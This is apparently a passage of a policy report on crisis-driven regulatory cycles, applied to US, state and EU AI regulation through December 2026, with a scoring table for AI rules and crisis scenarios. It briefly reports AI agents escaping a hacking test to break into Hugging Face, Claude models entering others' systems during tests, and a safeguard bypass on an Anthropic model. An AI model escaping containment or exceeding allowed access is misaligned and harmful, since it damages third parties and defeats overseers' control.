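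The charge that crisis laws are badly made is harder to test because there is no accepted measure of a law's quality. Romano argues that research gave little support to several Sarbanes-Oxley requirements, such as independent audit committees, and that they did not help banks withstand the crisis of 2008. The second point is weak because Congress wrote the Act to stop accounting fraud, which did not cause that crisis. A ready-made bill can also be good, as the 1938 drug law suggests, and some crisis laws pass slowly, such as Dodd-Frank, which took 22 months.

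Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress tends to repeal the laws that work badly, as it should if later changes mostly repaired mistakes. Repeals were most likely when a party had just won Congress after a long time out of power and its members agreed with one another. This undermines both Romano's hope for a calm review and Coffee's confidence that the cycle removes the flaws. However, Ragusa and Birkhead's evidence covers only repeals, and an agency that narrows a rule may be more interested in whether it works than Congress is.

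Sunset clauses have a record of their own, since Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that a great deal of what Congress passes has an end date. The outcomes depend heavily on who wants renewal:

- **Assault weapons.** A 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year limit. Its opponents were organized and its beneficiaries were not, and it expired in 2004.
- **Terrorism insurance.** After the September 2001 attacks, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. Insurers and property companies wanted the programme to continue, and Congress has renewed it four times, most recently until the end of 2027.
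- **Surveillance.** The PATRIOT Act put an end date on 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. When one of the others came up for renewal in 2015, after Edward Snowden's leaks, Congress ended the government's bulk collection of phone records.
- **Chemical plants.** In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the anti-terrorism programme, which the chemical industry also supported. One senator blocked a quick vote, and it lapsed.

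The first two cases fit Coffee's argument. The phone records case best supports Romano's, because the end date forced a decision on a programme that many legislators had come to regret, though only after a leak. The chemical programme failed because the Senate's 60-vote rule and crowded schedule, which ordinarily protect existing laws, make it hard to renew a law with a sunset clause.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how often crisis laws are mistakes, and on whether legislators can tell the good ones from the bad when they vote on renewal. If they can't, expiry removes good and bad laws alike. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, concludes that sunset clauses lack the benefits their supporters claim and damage the legislative process. But Underhill and Ayres (2022) suggest that the clauses also affect whether lawmakers reach a compromise. Some laws might not pass without an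 end date, and a temporary rule at least gives companies time to comply and supporters time to organize. A law could also require a review and a guaranteed vote but stay in force if Congress does nothing, which would partly address both sides' objections.

### A method for rating an AI rule

A rule's legal form shows how easily opponents could end it, and its other features help to predict whether anyone will want to and who will resist. Legal form is the quickest way to rate a rule and a good place to start. *Public Health Policies Have a Shelf Life* (2026), a post by the Arizona public health association AzPHA, rates federal policies this way. But the rules that are easiest to revoke are not always revoked. In a discussion under *How long do policy changes matter*, its author cites research that found executive orders are repealed even less often than the policies in the referendum study.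 Most orders are probably routine, and no later president cares enough to revoke them.

The rating therefore has two parts. The first is the easiest route to weakening the rule and who controls that route. The second is a score for each of the six features above, with 0 if the feature is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present.

The three rules scored here are hypothetical, and all apply to frontier developers. An executive order requires them to report their safety tests to a federal agency. In a voluntary accord, they promise to test their models before release. A licensing statute requires them to get a federal licence before releasing their most capable models. The order and the accord are scored as if they were a year old, and the statute has two scores because it would change most with time.

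| Feature | Executive order | Voluntary accord | Statute, year 1 | Statute, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized group that gains | 0 | 1: signatories hoping to avoid a law | 1: testing companies | 2: testing companies and licensed developers |
| Sunk compliance costs | 0: reports are cheap | 1: some testing staff | 0: no licences yet | 2 |
| Funded agency | 1: existing staff | 0 | 1: still hiring | 2 |
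| Clear text | 1 | 0 | 1: agency defines "most capable" | 1 |
| Early effect | 2 | 2 | 0: rules not written | 2 |
| Broad initial support | 0: one signature | 1 | 1: some votes from both parties | 1 |
| **Total out of 12** | **4** | **5** | **4** | **10** |

The scores are rough judgements, the equal weights are a simplification, and nobody has tested the scale on rules other than those that helped to suggest it. A difference of one or two points means nothing. Still, the new statute scores no better than the order, which is striking. In a statute's first years, almost its only advantage is that it is hard to repeal, and an agency can still miss deadlines or define "most capable" so narrowly that few models qualify. The score for year 5 assumes that the agency avoided these failures and issued licences. Some of the statute's new defenders would be licensed developers who like the barrier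 to new rivals, so a licensing rule that lasts is not necessarily a good one.

The easiest way to undo the executive order is for the next president to revoke it. If the parties disagree about the order, it will probably last until the other party wins the White House. If they agree, it could survive for decades. The easiest way to undo the accord is for one company to stop testing, perhaps without saying so. That is most likely when a rival that never signed is gaining on the signatories, and the accord could then fail within months. The statute will probably still be law after ten years, so it is more useful to forecast how many models it will still cover.

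The same method applies to provisions that loosen regulation. Suppose Congress passed the licensing statute together with a clause that pre-empts state AI laws. The clause would take effect at once and need no agency or budget, and every large developer would defend it. If its wording were clear, opponents would have to persuade Congress to remove it. In its first year, it would score much higher than the licensing duty, so states could lose their own rules permanently while the federal rules were still unwritten.

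## Has AI regulation followed the cycle so far?

AI regulation has followed the cycle only loosely so far. Rules tightened in 2023 and 2024, although no disaster had happened. US federal rules loosened in 2025, mainly because the presidency had changed hands, and in 2026 the same administration began to tighten them again while the boom continued. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier developers, and the only lasting American rules written for them came from three states.

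### 2023 and 2024: alarm before any disaster

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the alarm that followed was mostly about what later systems might do. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release.

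President Biden went further in an executive order on October 30, 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part bound companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for wartime supply, anyone training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) had to tell the government and hand over the results of safety tests. No publicly known model had reached that threshold, and the order set no standard for models to meet.

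The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release and the alarm that followed. The proposal mainly covered high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT, negotiators added duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. They reached a deal in December 2023, although France, Germany and Italy had wanted to leave those models to self-regulation. The Act came into force on August 1, 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, and they can face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

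American states also took up AI regulation. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. That August California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

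None of this matches Banner's history of securities law, in which new rules followed crashes rather than new technology. A plausible reason is that the people building AI were themselves warning of catastrophe, which nobody had done about the telegraph. In the United States, however, the warnings led only to a set of promises, a reporting duty and a bill that was vetoed. Colorado did pass a law, but it had little to do with catastrophe.

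### 2025: Washington loosens, the states tighten

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, as his party's platform had promised. The reporting duty had existed for less than 15 months. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

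Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, partly because the ban could have blocked laws on deepfakes and children's safety. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and the ban was clearly going to lose.

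California tried again with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require audits or a shutdown capability. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company with billions in revenue.

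New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and the Act starts to apply in January 2027.

About a week before she signed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. But a president can't cancel a state law by order. Only Congress or a court can pre-empt one, so the laws stayed in force while the administration looked for a way to challenge them.

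### The delays in Europe and Colorado

The European and Colorado laws both lost ground before their main parts took effect.

Colorado's law was due to take effect in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with misgivings, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law drops most of the duties to assess and manage risk and relies on notices and explanations for the people a decision affects.

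In Europe, the duties for high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready and European businesses were complaining about cost. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed that the duties would begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

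The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine companies over them a year later. The rules that matter most to frontier developers are therefore in force, while those that would have applied to many thousands of ordinary businesses are postponed. This is hard to explain by frontier developers' lobbying alone, and suggests that the number of firms that complain may also matter.

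### Spring and summer 2026: warning shots

The swing back toward regulation began in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Trump backed away from one proposed order on AI safety, which Mythos had partly inspired, and then signed another on June 2, as Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). He asked companies to let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release, and to help choose "trusted partners" that would get early access to secure critical infrastructure. Although these measures were voluntary, Cameron calls them a major shift from the administration's hands-off approach.

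Mythos also changed minds in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that pre-empted state AI laws. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (2026) reports that he finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who cited the model's hacking abilities as her reason. On June 4 they published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours.

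The administration took the harshest federal action of the year later that month, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. The department lifted the controls before the end of June. The episode, recounted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), shows that the government could already take a model off the market using a power Congress had written for something else.

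In mid-July, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People in the field call an incident that shows a danger without causing a catastrophe a warning shot. OpenAI described it as unprecedented and promised stronger protections around future tests. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the statement asked the government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research if necessary.

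Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, one of two bills that appeared that day. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, to report incidents and to preserve the evidence. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency. Companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the break-in and to the improvised use of export law in June. It also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported guaranteed shutdown, but an advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, ran the poll, and few people would oppose an off switch in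 the abstract.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is a better example of lawmakers using an existing proposal in a crisis. They turned the part of their June draft that covered frontier developers into a separate bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The Hugging Face break-in probably sped up the bill at most, since they had already negotiated its substance. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The break-in fell far short of those thresholds.

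### The window before the election

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products might threaten human survival. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, responded by pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. Lieu again promoted his kill switch proposal. Solender also noted that the parties now tend to cooperate in crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws of 2021 and 2022.

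Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating a more ambitious bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to try to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not yet agreed on who would run the safety tests or published any text.

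House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. On September 16, Everett and Gold reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably also in the weeks after it. He proposed a kill switch that the companies, not the government, would control. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

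As forecast, Congress passed nothing on frontier AI before the election. The election came only about two months after the warnings and less than four months after the break-in. Successful reforms have usually taken longer, so the lack of a law by then is weak evidence that reform has failed.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House acted instead. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. Mascellino set out the contents in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company should have four layers of checks:

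- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that verifies that those controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The wording about hacking is a response to incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems during tests, and Meta had disclosed one of its own.

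The accord had no dates at first. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee his policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The force's leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, but the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026).

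The deadlines were set in early December. By December 31, 2026, each signatory is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, adds that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without being audited.

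### The case for voluntary measures, and the reply

Trump's public case is about competition and growth. In mid-September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and pointed out that China did not intend to restrain its own companies. After signing the accord, he described it as morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Johnson argued more mildly that Congress should not smother American innovation.

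The administration could make a better argument, that the accord was faster than legislation. Its first deadlines came three months after it was signed, while a statute on the same subject would need a year or more of negotiation and then time to write the rules. The companies also know more about their models than any agency does, and a promise is easier to revise than a law if the first version is wrong. The accord also leaves room for later legislation, since the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

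Critics from both parties say this leaves the companies to judge themselves. "No industry gets to police itself," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal told Senate leaders that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress had already tried letting social media companies regulate themselves, and had failed.

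The critics have the stronger case, mainly because outsiders can't check whether the voluntary measures work. A White House official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished the framework for the reviews Trump requested in June, but would not say what was in it (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The June order also asked for a review before a model's release, so even a voluntary review that worked perfectly could have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. The accord closes that gap on paper because it also covers training. But outside oversight can be too weak to help, as it was for American auditors before Enron.

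The administration's defenders can fairly reply that its measures are stricter than they look. Since the export controls in June, every developer knows that the Commerce Department can shut down access to a model within days, so a promise to the government carries more weight now than it did in 2023. Hashim, Irwin and Ford, who write the newsletter Transformer, describe the administration's current practice as something close to approval before release. But the threat of a shutdown depends on the judgement of a few officials, so it may disappear when they change their minds or leave.

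### The midterms and the new bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3 and will schedule the hearings and votes from January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue that reached most voters through jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), found little sign that AI decided races outside local contests and ballot measures, despite the money that AI companies spent. The election is therefore a poor gauge of how much voters want rules on frontier developers.

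On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The case could matter as much as any of the bills, because a court could establish what care a developer owes to others without Congress acting.

Three federal bills on frontier AI were available by December 4. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them from the point of view of people who want strict rules. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

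| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage | Discussion draft, December 2 | Introduced December 3 | New version of the July bill |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
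| What a model needs | To meet federal safety standards before internal or outside use | Federal approval before release | No binding federal safety standard |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would closely fit the Hugging Face case. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs says the bill has civil penalties and a "targeted" emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Utah Republican, instead stresses that companies should be able to show they have done their homework and that Utah can keep its own safeguards.

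Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the emergency power would begin almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is improving. The delay is also a political problem, because if Congress passed the bill in July 2027, most of its duties would start in January 2029, when the next president takes office. A president who opposed them could weaken them before any company had spent much on compliance. A shorter delay might not help, though, since agencies can miss their deadlines, as they did after Dodd-Frank.

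The MONITOR Act takes the simplest approach, a licence, and has no Republican sponsor. The FRONTIER Act, which relies most on disclosure and outside checks, has lost support as it has grown stronger. Obernolte led the July version but has not formally joined the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking.

The pre-emption provisions have changed the most. In June, Republican support depended on a three-year override of state laws. In July, Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, still praised the bill for replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform ones (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. The argument for a single standard remains, however. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right think tank American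 Action Forum, argues that nationally consistent rules would reduce fragmentation and might support innovation. The Senate's September draft also overrode state laws, so the clause could easily return when a bill's sponsors need Republican votes.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He also worried that passing it would use up the opportunity to pass anything stronger. This is one reader's interpretation of a leaked draft, but it is relevant to whether Anthropic supports rules that would burden it.

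None of the three bills is likely to become law in its present form this year. The current Congress ends on January 3, a month after Schiff introduced his bill. The bills are best understood as opening positions for the next Congress, where any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### How well each phase fits

The table shows which way each level of government moved. They seldom moved together.

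| | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Tighter: duty to report large models | Looser: order revoked, campaign against state laws | Tighter: voluntary reviews, brief export controls, accord |
| Congress | No frontier law | Pre-emption of state laws rejected | Several bills, no frontier law |
| States | Colorado law; California veto | Tighter in California and New York; Colorado delay | Illinois law; narrower Colorado law; suit against OpenAI |
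| European Union | Tighter: AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models begin; delay of others proposed | High-risk duties postponed; fines possible for model developers |

Biden's order was revoked during an investment boom, as the cycle would predict, but the change of president explains the reversal better, as it did for chemical plants and offshore drilling. The boom had begun before Biden signed the order, so it doesn't explain the reversal by itself. There were also few rules to loosen. The cycle fits better if loosening includes the failure to write rules, as with crypto and with drugs before 1938. By that measure, Congress has left frontier AI lightly regulated through four years of growth.

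The boom also gives a rough test of Coffee's explanation against Gerding's. The public has been watching AI closely, and Coffee would expect rules to hold under that attention, while Gerding would not. The rules for frontier developers held. The Senate protected state laws, California's took effect, and the draft federal bills got stricter. Rules on AI in hiring and lending, which got much less attention, weakened. This favours Coffee only slightly, because most frontier rules are too new for anyone to have enforced them laxly.

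**Crisis.** Nothing that has happened so far counts as a crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed one company and its users, but it killed nobody and bankrupted nobody. It did have some features of a focusing event, since it was sudden and had an obvious culprit, and further disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI then made it look like part of a pattern. Mythos had even more influence on policy, although it had harmed nobody. Officials reacted to what the model could do rather than to damage it had done, which is rare in the history of other industries. The closest precedent may be the control of atomic energy in 1946, but atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities by then.

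**Reregulation.** The federal government has done very little, if only binding requirements and new money count. The June order, the August framework and the accord are all voluntary, and the export controls lasted less than a month. The states have done more. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But these laws were not a response to the break-in. California and New York had acted in 2025, and Illinois legislators passed their bill before the Great American AI Act appeared in early June, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Of the binding actions governments have taken since July, California's lawsuit can most plausibly be called a reaction to the incident.

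The hardest fact for the cycle to explain is that Trump tightened regulation at all. A theory based on party control would have predicted loose federal policy until at least January 2029. The most likely reason is that AI's hacking ability made AI safety a matter of national security, which Republicans find easier to regulate than bias or misinformation. The companies' own reports of the danger may also have mattered. Both reasons suggest that the tightening could stay limited to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

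**Erosion.** In Europe and Colorado, rules weakened before they applied, as the audit requirement of Sarbanes-Oxley did for small companies. Cost complaints, unfinished standards and fear of falling behind weakened them, although there had been no disaster for the public to forget. New York's law also lost some of its force between passage and signature. The American frontier laws have not otherwise eroded, but two of the three are less than a year old or have yet to take effect. Trump's order against state laws is the most serious threat to them. The Justice Department can sue without Congress, so the threat doesn't depend on the public losing interest.

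Someone forecasting from the cycle alone in January 2025 would have expected regulation to loosen until a disaster. That forecast was right about the White House for 16 months and then wrong, and it was wrong about California and New York from the start. If AI has a place in the cycle, it is late in a first boom, and warning shots have made new regulation politically possible before any crisis. Few industries in the historical record have been in that position. Drug makers before the sulfanilamide deaths are a partial parallel, since a reform bill was already pending in Congress.

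## Would an AI crisis work like a financial one?

An AI crisis would work like a financial one only if it started in the financial markets. If AI companies' finances collapsed, existing agencies could act, and the new rules would mostly concern debt and accounting. An accident or attack involving a powerful model would create pressure for rules on the models themselves. Financial crises are a weaker guide here, because the United States has no established AI regulator, the harm might be permanent, and the technology could change a great deal while Congress debated.

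### Four kinds of crisis

| Crisis | Who suffers | Who gets the blame | Who could act in the United States | Likely effect on rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment crash | Shareholders, pension savers, workers | AI executives and their lenders | SEC, Federal Reserve, Justice Department | Tighter on finance; safety rules may stall or loosen |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Whoever the system attacks or disrupts | The developer | Commerce Department, state attorneys general, courts | Tighter on testing and shutdown |
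| Misuse that causes mass harm | The public | The attackers, then the developer | FBI, Homeland Security, health agencies | Tighter on access to models; some loosening for defenders |
| Wave of job losses | Workers in exposed occupations | Employers, AI companies, the government | Labor Department, state benefit offices | More aid; few new rules on models |

These are judgements, since none of the four has yet happened on a large scale. The crises could also overlap, because a crash would put people out of work and a cyberattack could start a crash.

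Blame is easiest to assign after a loss of control, when an AI system does serious damage that nobody told it to do. The developer built the system and usually ran it, so there is no other obvious culprit. California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face only four months after it happened. The federal government would have to improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

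After a misuse disaster, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, much of the public's anger would be at the attackers. Congress might respond as it did in 2001, by giving investigators more power. If the attackers had used a model that anyone can download, perhaps a foreign one, opponents of regulation would argue that rules on American developers could not have stopped them. Others would want to give defenders stronger models with fewer restrictions, as some state legislators did when they loosened gun laws after mass shootings.

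Job losses lack a sudden event and a clear culprit. Companies can blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and in 2025 economists still disagreed about whether AI had reduced employment. The precedent for a response is 2020, when weekly unemployment claims rose from 2 million to 30 million and Congress added $600 a week to benefits. It later cut the supplement to $300, then let it end. Mass layoffs could still help a bill on frontier developers, because they would give legislators a reason to pass something about AI, and sponsors of other AI rules could attach them to that legislation.

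### How an investment crash would spread

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a March 2026 paper from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, describes how such a crash might happen and what Congress should have ready. It cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that companies will invest $5 trillion in AI infrastructure over five years and need $650 billion in yearly revenue to justify it. Revenue has grown quickly since then. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, it would take in $68 billion a year, about a tenth of what J.P. Morgan estimates the whole industry needs.

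If investors stopped expecting that revenue, they would stop lending or demand better terms. Cloud companies would halt construction, which would hurt chipmakers, builders and the smaller firms that rent out computing power. In the milder version, most of the damage would stay within the technology industry, as it did after 2000. Even then the Nasdaq index lost almost 80 percent of its value and took 15 years to recover.

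The crash would spread further if the companies owned parts of one another and hid their debts. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales that it funded itself. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its customer and its investment. Ramzanali gives the real example of an $8 billion data centre financed by two banks and guaranteed by Google. Anthropic is to be the data centre's customer, and Google is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it.

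Technology companies have also kept at least $120 billion of debt off their balance sheets by placing it in separate legal entities. Much of the money comes from pension funds and insurers, so ordinary savers would share any losses. A fall on the scale of the dot-com crash could cost American households more than $20 trillion, compared with the $17 trillion they lost between 2007 and 2009.

Ramzanali wants Congress to start debating eight reforms before anything goes wrong:

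- a ban on circular investments, and on large debts that don't disclose where the money came from, along with an end to state and local subsidies for data centres
- prosecution of any fraud that contributed to the crash
- a public cloud computing service, built from data centres that bankrupt companies have to sell cheaply
- public money for useful AI research that companies stop funding
- larger unemployment benefits, a federal jobs programme for digital workers and limits on workplace surveillance
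- a "Glass-Steagall for AI" that would stop companies that make AI software from owning data centres or chip businesses
- utility-style rules for chips, cloud computing and AI models, with a new agency to enforce them
- a ban on using personal data to target advertising or to set individual prices and wages

According to the benefits proposal, states can ask to waive the work requirements for food aid and Medicaid where local unemployment is high. But AI layoffs would probably hit particular occupations across the country, so few places might qualify even if millions of people lost their jobs.

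The paper argues for preparing early on the grounds that Congress put Dodd-Frank together too quickly for serious debate. This is only partly convincing, since the Act took 22 months and much of its later weakness came from slow rule-writing. Some of the eight reforms, such as the advertising ban, also have little to do with a crash. They look like the ready-made proposals Romano criticizes, which are kept on hand until a crisis makes it possible to pass them.

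Few items on the list concern dangerous models, so a crash could tighten AI regulation substantially without changing the rules on frontier safety. It might even weaken those rules, because struggling companies would say they could not afford more testing, and a government trying to save jobs might agree. But a crash could also make legislators less willing to side with the industry, as the 2008 crisis did for a while with the largest banks.

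### What a crisis needs to produce lasting agreements

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), from the think tank Chatham House, argues that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible for now and that a crisis may offer the only realistic opening for them. It compares three crises.

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made the G20 the main forum for economic policy, created the Financial Stability Board out of an older body, and agreed on the Basel III standards for bank capital. Wilkinson and colleagues think this worked because all the major economies were in trouble at once, experts understood how the panic spread, the institutions already existed, and a few officials had emergency powers. Poorer countries had little say in rules that also affected them.

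In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking their files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and a lone researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain then centralized its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had authority over the problem.

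The COVID-19 pandemic killed more than 7 million people by official counts and probably 19 to 36 million in all. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, governments argued over where the virus came from, and rich countries competed for vaccines. The agreement that followed leaves important commitments, such as fair access to vaccines, vague or non-binding.

From these cases the paper draws four conditions that make lasting rules more likely:

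- The problem is clear and hard to deny.
- The harm falls on all the major powers equally.
- The affected field has experts whom people trust.
- Institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

Only the first case is a clear international success, so the conditions come close to simply describing 2008. Equal harm, in particular, may help without being necessary. The paper counts the international response to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident as a success because binding conventions on nuclear safety followed, yet the accident did far more damage to the Soviet Union than to the United States.

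An investment crash would meet the four conditions best, because central banks and the Financial Stability Board could coordinate the response, but it would mostly produce financial rules. An AI-assisted attack on banks or hospitals in many countries might also meet them fairly well. An engineered pathogen of uncertain origin would be more like COVID-19, and the countries involved might spend their effort accusing one another. The crises most relevant to frontier AI are the ones the fewest institutions are ready to handle.

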